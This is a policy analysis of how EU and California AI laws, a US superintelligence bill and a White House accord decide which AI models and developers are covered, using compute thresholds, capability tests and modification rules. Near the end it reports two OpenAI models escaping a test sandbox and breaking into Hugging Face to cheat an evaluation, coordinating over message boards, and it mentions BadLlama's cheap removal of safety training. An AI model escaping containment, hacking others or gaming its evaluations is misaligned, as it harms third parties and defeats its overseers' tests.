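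The bill also covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors' own press release says current models can already automate research to build smarter AI. The release also says these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed characteristic. By the sponsors' description, the ban would cover models that the leading laboratories are developing today.

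Whether this makes the definition overinclusive depends on the bill's purpose. Its sponsors want to pause advanced development, so they may intend to cover the leading models. But the wording has no obvious lower limit. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with research. Reason notes that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualification. A modest coding tool that runs experiments without supervision arguably automates part of AI research too.

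The penalties make this vagueness much more serious than it would be in a law that only required a notice. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A narrower ban could specify a test, a minimum result and an agency to measure it.

### Coverage by name

A government can avoid the problem of definition by naming companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as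 "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

With a list of named companies, each company knows whether the accord applies to it, nobody has to count operations or run a test, and the government can start immediately. The list can also include a firm for reasons that a trigger based on models would miss. Nvidia, for example, matters to the industry mainly because it makes the chips that other developers use.

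But this list covers only companies that agreed to join. It does not bind a rival that did not join or a start-up that reaches the frontier next year, and the government cannot make members keep their voluntary promises. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. A binding accord would need a rule for adding and removing companies. Without one, officials could spare their friends and burden their critics, and other companies could not predict whether they would be added.

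Such a rule might resemble the EU's designation power. The Commission can also name an individual model, which brings its provider under the heavier duties, but it has to apply published criteria and consider requests for reassessment. Designation takes longer than inviting six companies to the White House, but it can cover a company against its will.

### Capability triggers and the four firms

Firm A's newest model would almost certainly meet the EU's comparative definition, since the firm is a large laboratory near the frontier. Under a definition written by CAISI, the model would be covered if it performed well on tests of dangerous tasks, even though training took only 6 × 10^25 operations. Keeping the model private would not change its capabilities, but the regulator would need access to unreleased models to measure them. If Firm A used the model to automate its own AI research, the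 superintelligence bill would ban it. The White House accord would apply to Firm A only if it had signed.

Firm B's result is harder to predict. If its model lags well behind the best ones, a capability trigger would exclude the firm and spare it the cost of contesting the EU's presumption. If the firm has found an unusually efficient training method and its model matches the best ones, the trigger would cover it despite its $40 million in revenue. Either way, the firm would have to pay for the tests before it knew whether it was covered.

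Firm C's loan model has none of the capabilities these definitions cover, so the bank falls outside all of them, even though it can refuse loans unfairly.

A capability trigger may burden Firm D the most. The scores for GPT-4o and o3 show that further training can raise a model's capabilities substantially, so Firm D could push an open-weight model over a capability line with far less compute than the original developer used. It would have to test the model again after each substantial round of training. Under the superintelligence bill, Firm D would break the law just by possessing an open-weight model that already displayed one of the precursor traits, even if it hadn't improved the model.

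## Does training compute still identify the models that matter?

A compute threshold can miss models that became highly capable with modest training compute (underinclusion) and cover models that the rest of the field has surpassed (overinclusion). Evidence of both errors accumulated during 2025 and 2026, and the most direct evidence of underinclusion came from a leading developer.

### What Anthropic disclosed

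On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some used considerably less compute than the 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his remarks. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses.

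SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a figure for the main training run alone would not show that a model falls below it. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish has clarified that Anthropic's figure includes this later training. If so, these models fall below SB 53's threshold.

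Anthropic did not say which models it meant or give a figure for each. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that it meant models including Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If he is right, the threshold missed Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-highest capability score of any model Epoch AI tracked when Anthropic released it in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* page.

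SB 53 would still cover Anthropic if any of its models passed 10^26 operations of training compute. But, as with Firm A, the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not apply to Anthropic's models below that threshold, however capable they were.

McCandlish also blames the 10^26 threshold for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. A law can miss an incident for reasons other than its threshold, such as how it defines the incidents companies must report, so these cases are weaker evidence against the threshold than the figures for Claude.

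### How models get by with less training compute

Developers can get more capability from the same training compute by improving a model's design, choosing its training data more carefully or changing the training procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but beats it on several benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. This progress may accelerate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that finding better algorithms is intellectual work, which AI may take over relatively early. McCandlish also expects that capabilities could improve faster even if training runs grow little.

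California and the EU both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so it weakens the threshold only if it adds more capability per operation than the main training run does. It seems to have done so in the first models trained to reason step by step. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet the later model scored about 10 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. The comparison is rough because the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also cautions that Anthropic tested the models under different settings.

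Epoch AI notes that its capability index began rising faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived and developers focused more on reinforcement learning.

A model can also become more capable by doing more computation each time somebody uses it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^11 operations per token and about 10^14 for a direct answer of 1,000 tokens. If the model first writes 49,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to about 5 × 10^15, fifty times as much. The answer may be far better, but the model's training compute has not changed. A customer who pays for longer reasoning can therefore get more capability from a model after the regulator has classified it.

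Distillation can also add capability that isn't reflected in a model's compute total, because the EU doesn't count the compute that trained the larger model. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 may have gained some of its ability from a larger Anthropic model through distillation. A law may still cover a company that trains both models, because of the larger one, but a company that trains on the outputs of a rival's model may have no model above the threshold.

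### An early warning from o1-mini

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, was an example of the problem two years before Anthropic's disclosure. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini and its successors, o3-mini and o4-mini, are small enough that they probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. That would put all three below even the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch index. The table lists these scores beside Epoch AI's compute estimates. "High" means that the model reasoned at length before answering.

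| OpenAI model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| o1-mini (high) | probably below 10^25 | 2.16 |
| o3-mini (high) | probably below 10^25 | 2.29 |
| o4-mini (high) | probably below 10^25 | 2.47 |

Among the first three models, those trained with more compute score higher, as supporters of compute thresholds would expect. The small reasoning models don't fit this pattern. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4 and probably misses o1-mini, even though o1-mini outscores GPT-4 by about half as much as GPT-5 does.

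The table somewhat overstates how well the small models compare with GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, at which these small models are particularly good. o1-mini's lead over GPT-4.5 is small, and GPT-4.5 might well come out ahead in a test of broad knowledge. A general score also can't show how the two compare on a specific subject that worries a regulator, such as biological weapons.

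### The arithmetic of algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues also estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. They assume that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is the amount of capability that extra compute adds, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same training method. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

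If b rises by 0.297, a developer can reach the same capability with ln F lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means dividing the compute by e^1.77, or roughly 6. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would then need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model that only just reached SB 53's threshold in December 2024 while using well below the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of SB 53's.

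The sixfold figure is very uncertain, which matters because the rate determines how long a threshold remains useful. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, depending on which Llama family they used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older estimate of about threefold, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites an even slower historical rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months.

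| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (doubling every 16 months) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 20 times (based on Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Each row starts from a capability that needs 10^26 operations. If legislators set a threshold to match a particular dangerous capability, some models with that capability would fall below the threshold within a year, even at the slowest rate.

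Cheaper chips add to the effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the price of computation also falls by a factor of 1.3 a year. If that is right, the cost of a given capability falls almost eightfold in a year. A $70 million training run could then be matched a year later for about $9 million, which is within reach of many more companies.

The estimate could lead a legislator to expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall too slowly or too quickly. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, so a company that can learn from a rival's model might catch up with even less compute than they estimate. But they assumed that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little at small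 scale and much more at large scale. If so, part of the measured gain is available only to developers with large budgets, and the compute needed for a given capability will not keep falling sixfold as training runs get smaller.

Compute still matters even as algorithms improve. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best score rises by about 0.55 a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, which Ho and colleagues' formula converts into a gain of 0.27. Better algorithms add about 0.30. By this estimate, compute and algorithms contributed about equally to progress up to late 2025, although Kaplan and McCandlish attribute more of the recent gains to algorithms.

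### How many models the thresholds cover

The evidence of overinclusion is mainly counts of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, the EU's first indication that a model is general-purpose. Fewer than half met Epoch AI's criteria for a "notable" model, such as wide use or a record benchmark score. Epoch AI's separate list for the 10^25 threshold, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models, and the group could not rule out another 22. The first model it believed had passed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025.

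Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the totals up to 2028. They projected how much compute the world would devote to AI, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that compute between large and small models in the same proportions as in the past. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

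| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI instead based its forecast on investment in the largest training run. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts are close, but they rely on the same database, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their intervals. This was an easy test because they had fitted the model to data from those years.

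Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which fits these forecasts. Experts and EU governments had already urged the Commission to update the threshold.

The forecasts for 10^26 look less reliable since Anthropic's disclosure. Both assume that compute will be spread across models much as it was before. If a leading company can make most of its frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer models may pass that threshold than expected. The regulator would then have less work because the law was missing capable models.

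These numbers do not directly show how many companies or models a law would cover. Some of the models are available only in China, and one company may have developed several. But a law might treat DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as two models, while Epoch AI counts them as one because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

### Why a fixed threshold attracts both complaints

Whether the threshold covers too many models depends on whether the law aims to follow the most advanced models of the moment or to cover every model above a certain level of danger, both aims that Toner and Fist describe. A rise in the number of covered models does not by itself show that the threshold is too broad. If every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could help someone make a weapon, two hundred of them would be a stronger reason for oversight than twenty.

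Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and wants it to serve the same purpose two years later. If the aim is to cover models near the frontier, and the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold should rise to 2.5 × 10^26. If the aim is to cover a fixed level of danger, and algorithms improve sixfold a year, it should fall to about 2.8 × 10^23. These figures differ by a factor of 900, so people with different aims will disagree about whether a threshold left at 10^25 is far too low or far too high.

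Neither adjustment works well. A threshold near 10^23 operations would cover hundreds of models, most of them harmless. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would give a regulator a steadier workload of 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the largest runs now take about 10^27 operations, as Sacks estimated, the threshold would be 10^26 and would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Raising the threshold therefore keeps the list short but may leave out some of the most capable models.

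### What supporters of compute thresholds can reply

Heim and Koessler always described compute as a crude first filter, and Kumar and Manning still consider it useful for that purpose. A first filter can tolerate overinclusion, because the regulator can examine an outdated model that the threshold covers and lift the duties with some paperwork. But the regulator never examines the models that the filter misses, so the threshold should err on the low side.

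Legislators can also move the threshold. McCandlish says that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. He expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models. He says it may also affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes its training is more efficient, though he concedes that it cannot see their figures.

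If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the compute threshold would offset only about 15 months of progress. The lower threshold would probably have missed o1-mini even in 2024. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. At the same rate of progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall sixfold between recommendations.

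The best remaining argument for using training compute is that new dangers are likely to appear first in the very largest models, because a developer with the best algorithms and the most compute should still be ahead of one with only the algorithms. Anthropic's statement covered "most" of its 2026 releases, so its most capable models may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient. If so, another developer using those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match it. McCandlish also regards compute as an essential resource for AI research.

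As with company triggers, this is a good argument for early warning. It does not show that models below the threshold are safe, since other developers can reach last year's most worrying abilities with much less compute this year. backslashN similarly concludes that proposed international agreements to monitor only large computing clusters may underestimate how soon smaller ones could become dangerous.

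### The missing data

The dispute continues partly because almost nobody outside the companies can compare each model's training compute with its capability. Capability scores are public. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* page, for example, gives that model a score of 160, the fourth-highest at its release in May 2026. But leading developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepts that even Anthropic's limited disclosure has a drawback.

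Outside estimates of training compute cannot replace the missing figures. When a developer publishes too little about a model's size or hardware, Epoch AI often infers its training compute from its benchmark scores. Using those estimates to test whether compute predicts capability would be circular. The estimates were also wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it knew. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, which would put the model above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold. Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, because the extra computation they do when answering raises their scores.

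A useful dataset would give each model's total training compute, with separate figures for the main run, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. It would identify any larger model that the developer distilled the model from. It would also include the model's release date and its scores on a general index and on tests of dangerous capabilities, along with how much compute the model used to answer. Davidson has called on AI companies to publish data on algorithmic progress for a different purpose, and some of that data would also help here.

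With data on models' training compute and capabilities, a regulator could check how often a proposed threshold would miss capable models or cover weak ones. It could count how many of the past year's 20 most capable models were trained with less than 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations, and how many models above each threshold performed poorly on every dangerous-capability test. It could also check whether, among models released within a few months of each other, those trained with more compute are still more capable. If they are, a threshold could work as long as someone updates it often. If models regularly outperform others of the same age that were trained with much more compute, the law would need another criterion even with frequent updates.

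The European Commission is in the best position to start testing whether training compute still identifies the models that matter, because providers' notifications already give it compute figures and, in contested cases, evidence of capability. But most notifications concern models that have met the compute threshold or soon will. To find out which models the threshold misses, the Commission would also need compute figures for capable models below it.

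## Who counts as the developer, and when coverage begins

A regulator that knew every model's training compute would still have to decide which company is responsible for each model, and from what date. This is easy when one company trains a model and sells it under its own name, but harder when a start-up retrains a model from another country or a laboratory uses a model privately for months before releasing it.

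In the EU, a retailer that markets a model under its own name is the provider, even if it paid a contractor to build the model. California's SB 53 instead covers the person who trained the model or began training it, who in this case would seem to be the contractor.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission asks whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the line is:

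3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

By the 6 × P × D formula, the compute for further training of the same model is proportional to the number of tokens, so a modifier would reach the threshold by training Llama 3.1 on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of Meta's total. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the chips alone would cost about $9 million. The Commission accepts that few modifiers reach this level today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

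The Commission chose a ratio because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more operations than training a small one. A fixed number would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic-risk models, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

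Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model, because developers keep the figure secret. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. A developer's secrecy can therefore create duties for a company that modifies its model. If the original took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, a modifier that knew this would become a provider after using 3 × 10^24 operations of its own, while one that could not estimate it would become a provider at one-ninetieth of that amount.

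### Small changes that matter

The one-third rule is based on the assumption, often wrong, that a modification's importance depends on how much compute it takes. By Erben and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek used only about a quarter as much compute on R1 after the main training run as it did on the main run. Another company could have done the same work on DeepSeek's base model, turned it into a strong reasoning model, and stayed below the threshold.

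Removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute than the one-third test requires, so the test would miss such a change. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write that modifiers can increase risk by making a model more capable or by weakening its safety features, sometimes unintentionally. They cite BadLlama, an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider, because the one-third threshold is only indicative, but it would first have to learn of the change.

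Williams and colleagues would begin with the original developer. They expect that regulation will have to make these developers protect against dangerous modifications, for instance by limiting what customers can change. But no developer can predict every modification, and a cautious one might forbid harmless changes. So Williams and colleagues also want governments to monitor modifiers and be ready to regulate those that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Oversight of modifiers matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot control what people do with downloaded copies.

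The one-third rule can also leave a large model with no provider responsible for its systemic risk. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. But the original developer stayed below that threshold and the other company added less than a third of the original compute, so on these numbers alone, neither has to notify the Commission.

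SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The EU's threshold, one third of the original model's training compute, is close to that for an original trained with 10^26 operations and about eleven times as high for one trained with 10^27.

### Does a fine-tuner inherit the original compute under SB 53?

SB 53 has no separate threshold for companies that modify existing models. To determine whether a model is a frontier model, the law counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative. But it is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the operations that the original developer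 used.

*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, gives the example of Airbnb. The home-rental company makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen counted toward Airbnb's total, Airbnb might count as a frontier developer. Its revenue would also put it in the class with the heaviest duties, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI.

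If fine-tuners inherit nothing, the law may miss companies much closer to its purpose. Curl's examples are Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which sell AI applications. They could fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities at or near the frontier with little oversight.

The Airbnb example applies only to a version of Qwen trained with about 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI's figures, training Qwen-2.5 72B took less than a tenth of that, so ordinary fine-tuning would not bring it near the threshold. Airbnb and a regulator may not know the total for other versions, because developers do not always disclose it.

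Curl suggests a compromise in which California would count a model's cumulative compute but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl admits that the approach has its own ambiguities, and it would probably leave application companies arguing about whether fine-tuning counts as AI development. Curl assumes that the California Department of Technology can change the definition, but SB 53 only allows it to recommend changes to the legislature.

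The statute may already contain a narrower answer. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Read literally, a fine-tuned Qwen could be a frontier model without Airbnb being a frontier developer, because Alibaba used almost all the compute. That reading would also leave Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI outside the law. But the same clause refers back to the cumulative count, so a court could instead conclude that Alibaba's compute counts toward Airbnb's total. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, still listed which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53.

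When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, Curl thinks California may need to count the larger model's compute as well as the smaller one's. Otherwise, the developer could release only the smaller model and avoid the duties that apply at release.

New York removed distillation from the final version of its law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, suggests the state may have done so because a rule that names one technique would miss small, powerful models that developers make in other ways.

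### Which open-weight models the EU exempts

The AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but many open-weight models do not qualify. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model freely. According to the European Commission, a licence fails this test if it allows only research use, or requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. A model is also disqualified if its provider charges for access, offers it only on a website that shows advertisements, or collects users' personal data for purposes other than security. The provider must also publish the model's parameters and information about its design and use.

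Providers that meet these conditions do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about that data.

None of these exemptions apply if the model poses systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well over 10^25 operations, so it would not qualify for any of them, whatever its licence, unless Meta persuaded the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

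SB 53's definitions do not exempt open-weight models. The law defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for modification or copying, so a frontier developer that releases a model's parameters must publish the same transparency report as one that sells access.

### Developers in other countries

The AI Act covers foreign developers whose models reach the EU market. Unless the open-source exemption applies, they must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider.

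A model can also reach the EU inside another company's product. Suppose a laboratory in Singapore supplies a model to a software company in Canada, which builds it into an application and sells that in Spain. The Commission would treat the laboratory as the model's provider, even though the laboratory sold nothing in Europe. The laboratory can avoid this by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. The Canadian company then becomes the provider of both the model and the application.

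This rule makes at least one company in the chain responsible for the model. But the Canadian company may not know how the laboratory trained the model, so it could be required to document facts it cannot find out. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but that would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

SB 53's definitions refer to any "person" who trains a frontier model and do not mention where that person is, whereas New York's law requires some activity in the state. According to a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces, supporters of SB 1047 argued that a company could not escape that bill by moving elsewhere, because it applied to any company doing business in California. That argument is convincing for a company that needs Californian customers, but much weaker for a foreign developer that publishes a model online and has no staff,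 assets or sales in the state, because a Californian court may have no authority over the developer and no practical way to collect a fine.

In that case, California could more easily regulate a local company that uses the model. But SB 53 gives that company no duties if it only runs the model, and perhaps none if it fine-tunes it. A powerful open-weight model from abroad could therefore be widely used in California without anyone there being responsible for it under the law. This is the best argument for counting the original training compute toward a fine-tuner's total, though that would still leave out companies that use the model unchanged.

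### Training, internal use and release

Laboratories often use a model themselves before they release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Company documents indicate that Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 available internally before release, as did OpenAI with GPT-5.5, though Pistillo does not say for how long.

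A law that applied only from release would have imposed no duties during GPT-4's six months of internal use. In that time, somebody could have stolen the model, or staff could have relied on its faulty work.

A law that applies from the start of training covers this period but depends partly on the developer's plans. SB 53 covers a developer that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. If a developer plans to use 8 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 does not cover it until it decides to add more than 2 × 10^25, perhaps through reinforcement learning. A law based on training also covers models that developers abandon halfway. It does not cover a company that buys or steals a finished model and uses it privately without training it.

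The EU and California each attach different duties to different stages:

| Stage | EU, systemic-risk models | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Provider notifies the Commission if it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP | Law covers a developer that intends to pass 10^26 FLOP |
| Internal use | Clearly covered only in some cases | Large developers assess and manage the risks and report summaries to the state |
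| Release | Model is on the market and all duties apply | Developer publishes a transparency report |

In the EU, the main difficulty is how to treat a model that the developer never intends to release. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the market, and the Act's definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. But the European Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main training run and expects providers to manage systemic risks from that point. These rules are consistent if the developer plans to release the model, but it is unclear how they apply if it plans to keep the model private.

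The Commission's guidelines cover some private use. A model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that used its own general-purpose model to decide claims would therefore be covered. A laboratory that used a model only to design the next one could argue that it was not covered. The Commission might reply that the next model is a product and that the private model was essential to making it.

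Pistillo considers it an open question how far the AI Act covers internal use. One argument for coverage is that the Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, including for their own use. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to foreign companies if people use their systems' output in the EU. The main arguments against coverage rest on two exemptions in Article 2, one for systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, and one for research, testing and development before a system or model is put into service or placed on the market.

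The word "sole" limits the research exemption, so a laboratory could not easily rely on it for a model that also reviewed contracts or job applications. But the Act's definition of "putting into service" covers only AI systems, and its duties on general-purpose models depend on placing them on the market. A laboratory's internal tool might therefore be covered as a system while the model inside it is not subject to the duties on systemic risk. That would be odd, because the EU's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

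SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it reviews risks before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models and the danger that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A three-month schedule would have given the state about two summaries during the six months OpenAI kept GPT-4 private.

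These duties apply only to large developers and to models above 10^26 operations. A start-up might have raised $2 billion, have almost no revenue and have trained one frontier model, which it keeps private. It would be a frontier developer, but it would not have to provide a safety framework or summaries of internal risks, because its revenue is too low. It would not have to provide a transparency report until it released the model. Its main duties would be to report critical safety incidents and not to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

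The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, most reportable incidents must involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat in an internal evaluation. Such a break-in, if it injured nobody, would normally count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

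In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand the AI law it had once lobbied against. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents, such as bypassing another organisation's security controls. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the request. He thinks the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

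OpenAI's proposal would add duties during training without changing which developers the law covers. Critics worry that smaller companies would find these duties harder to afford. AB 1 would also add a duty before release by requiring the risk assessment before internal use.

### Systems built from several models

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that, according to OpenAI staff, the models in the Hugging Face incident worked together through message boards. Many AI products also combine models, such as one that plans a task and others that carry out parts of it. A compute threshold usually applies to each model separately, so a powerful combination may consist entirely of models that don't exceed the threshold.

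Suppose a company builds an automated research assistant from five models, each trained separately with 8 × 10^24 operations. Training all five took 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models, but no single model exceeds it. If the company merged the models' parameters, the Commission would add the five figures together and presume that the merged model posed systemic risk. Keeping the models separate avoids that presumption, even if they work better together.

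The one-third rule does not help either. Williams and colleagues count "scaffolding" as a kind of modification. Scaffolding is software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, divide up tasks or work with other models. It can make a model much more useful but uses no training compute.

SB 53 leaves slightly more room to cover such a system, because it defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" and a regulator might argue that the five models together form one model. The company could reply that it trained five models and that the law's threshold applies to each. The definition of catastrophic risk favours the company, because it requires an incident involving a frontier model. If neither the system nor any part of it counts as a frontier model, even a disaster would fall outside the definition.

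Legislators could require companies to add up the compute for every model in a system, but the total would often be misleading. Five fine-tuned copies of one model share the same original training, so counting it five times would exaggerate their power. A company that rents models from three different developers may not know how much compute was used to train any of them. It could also swap models from day to day, and its legal status could change each time.

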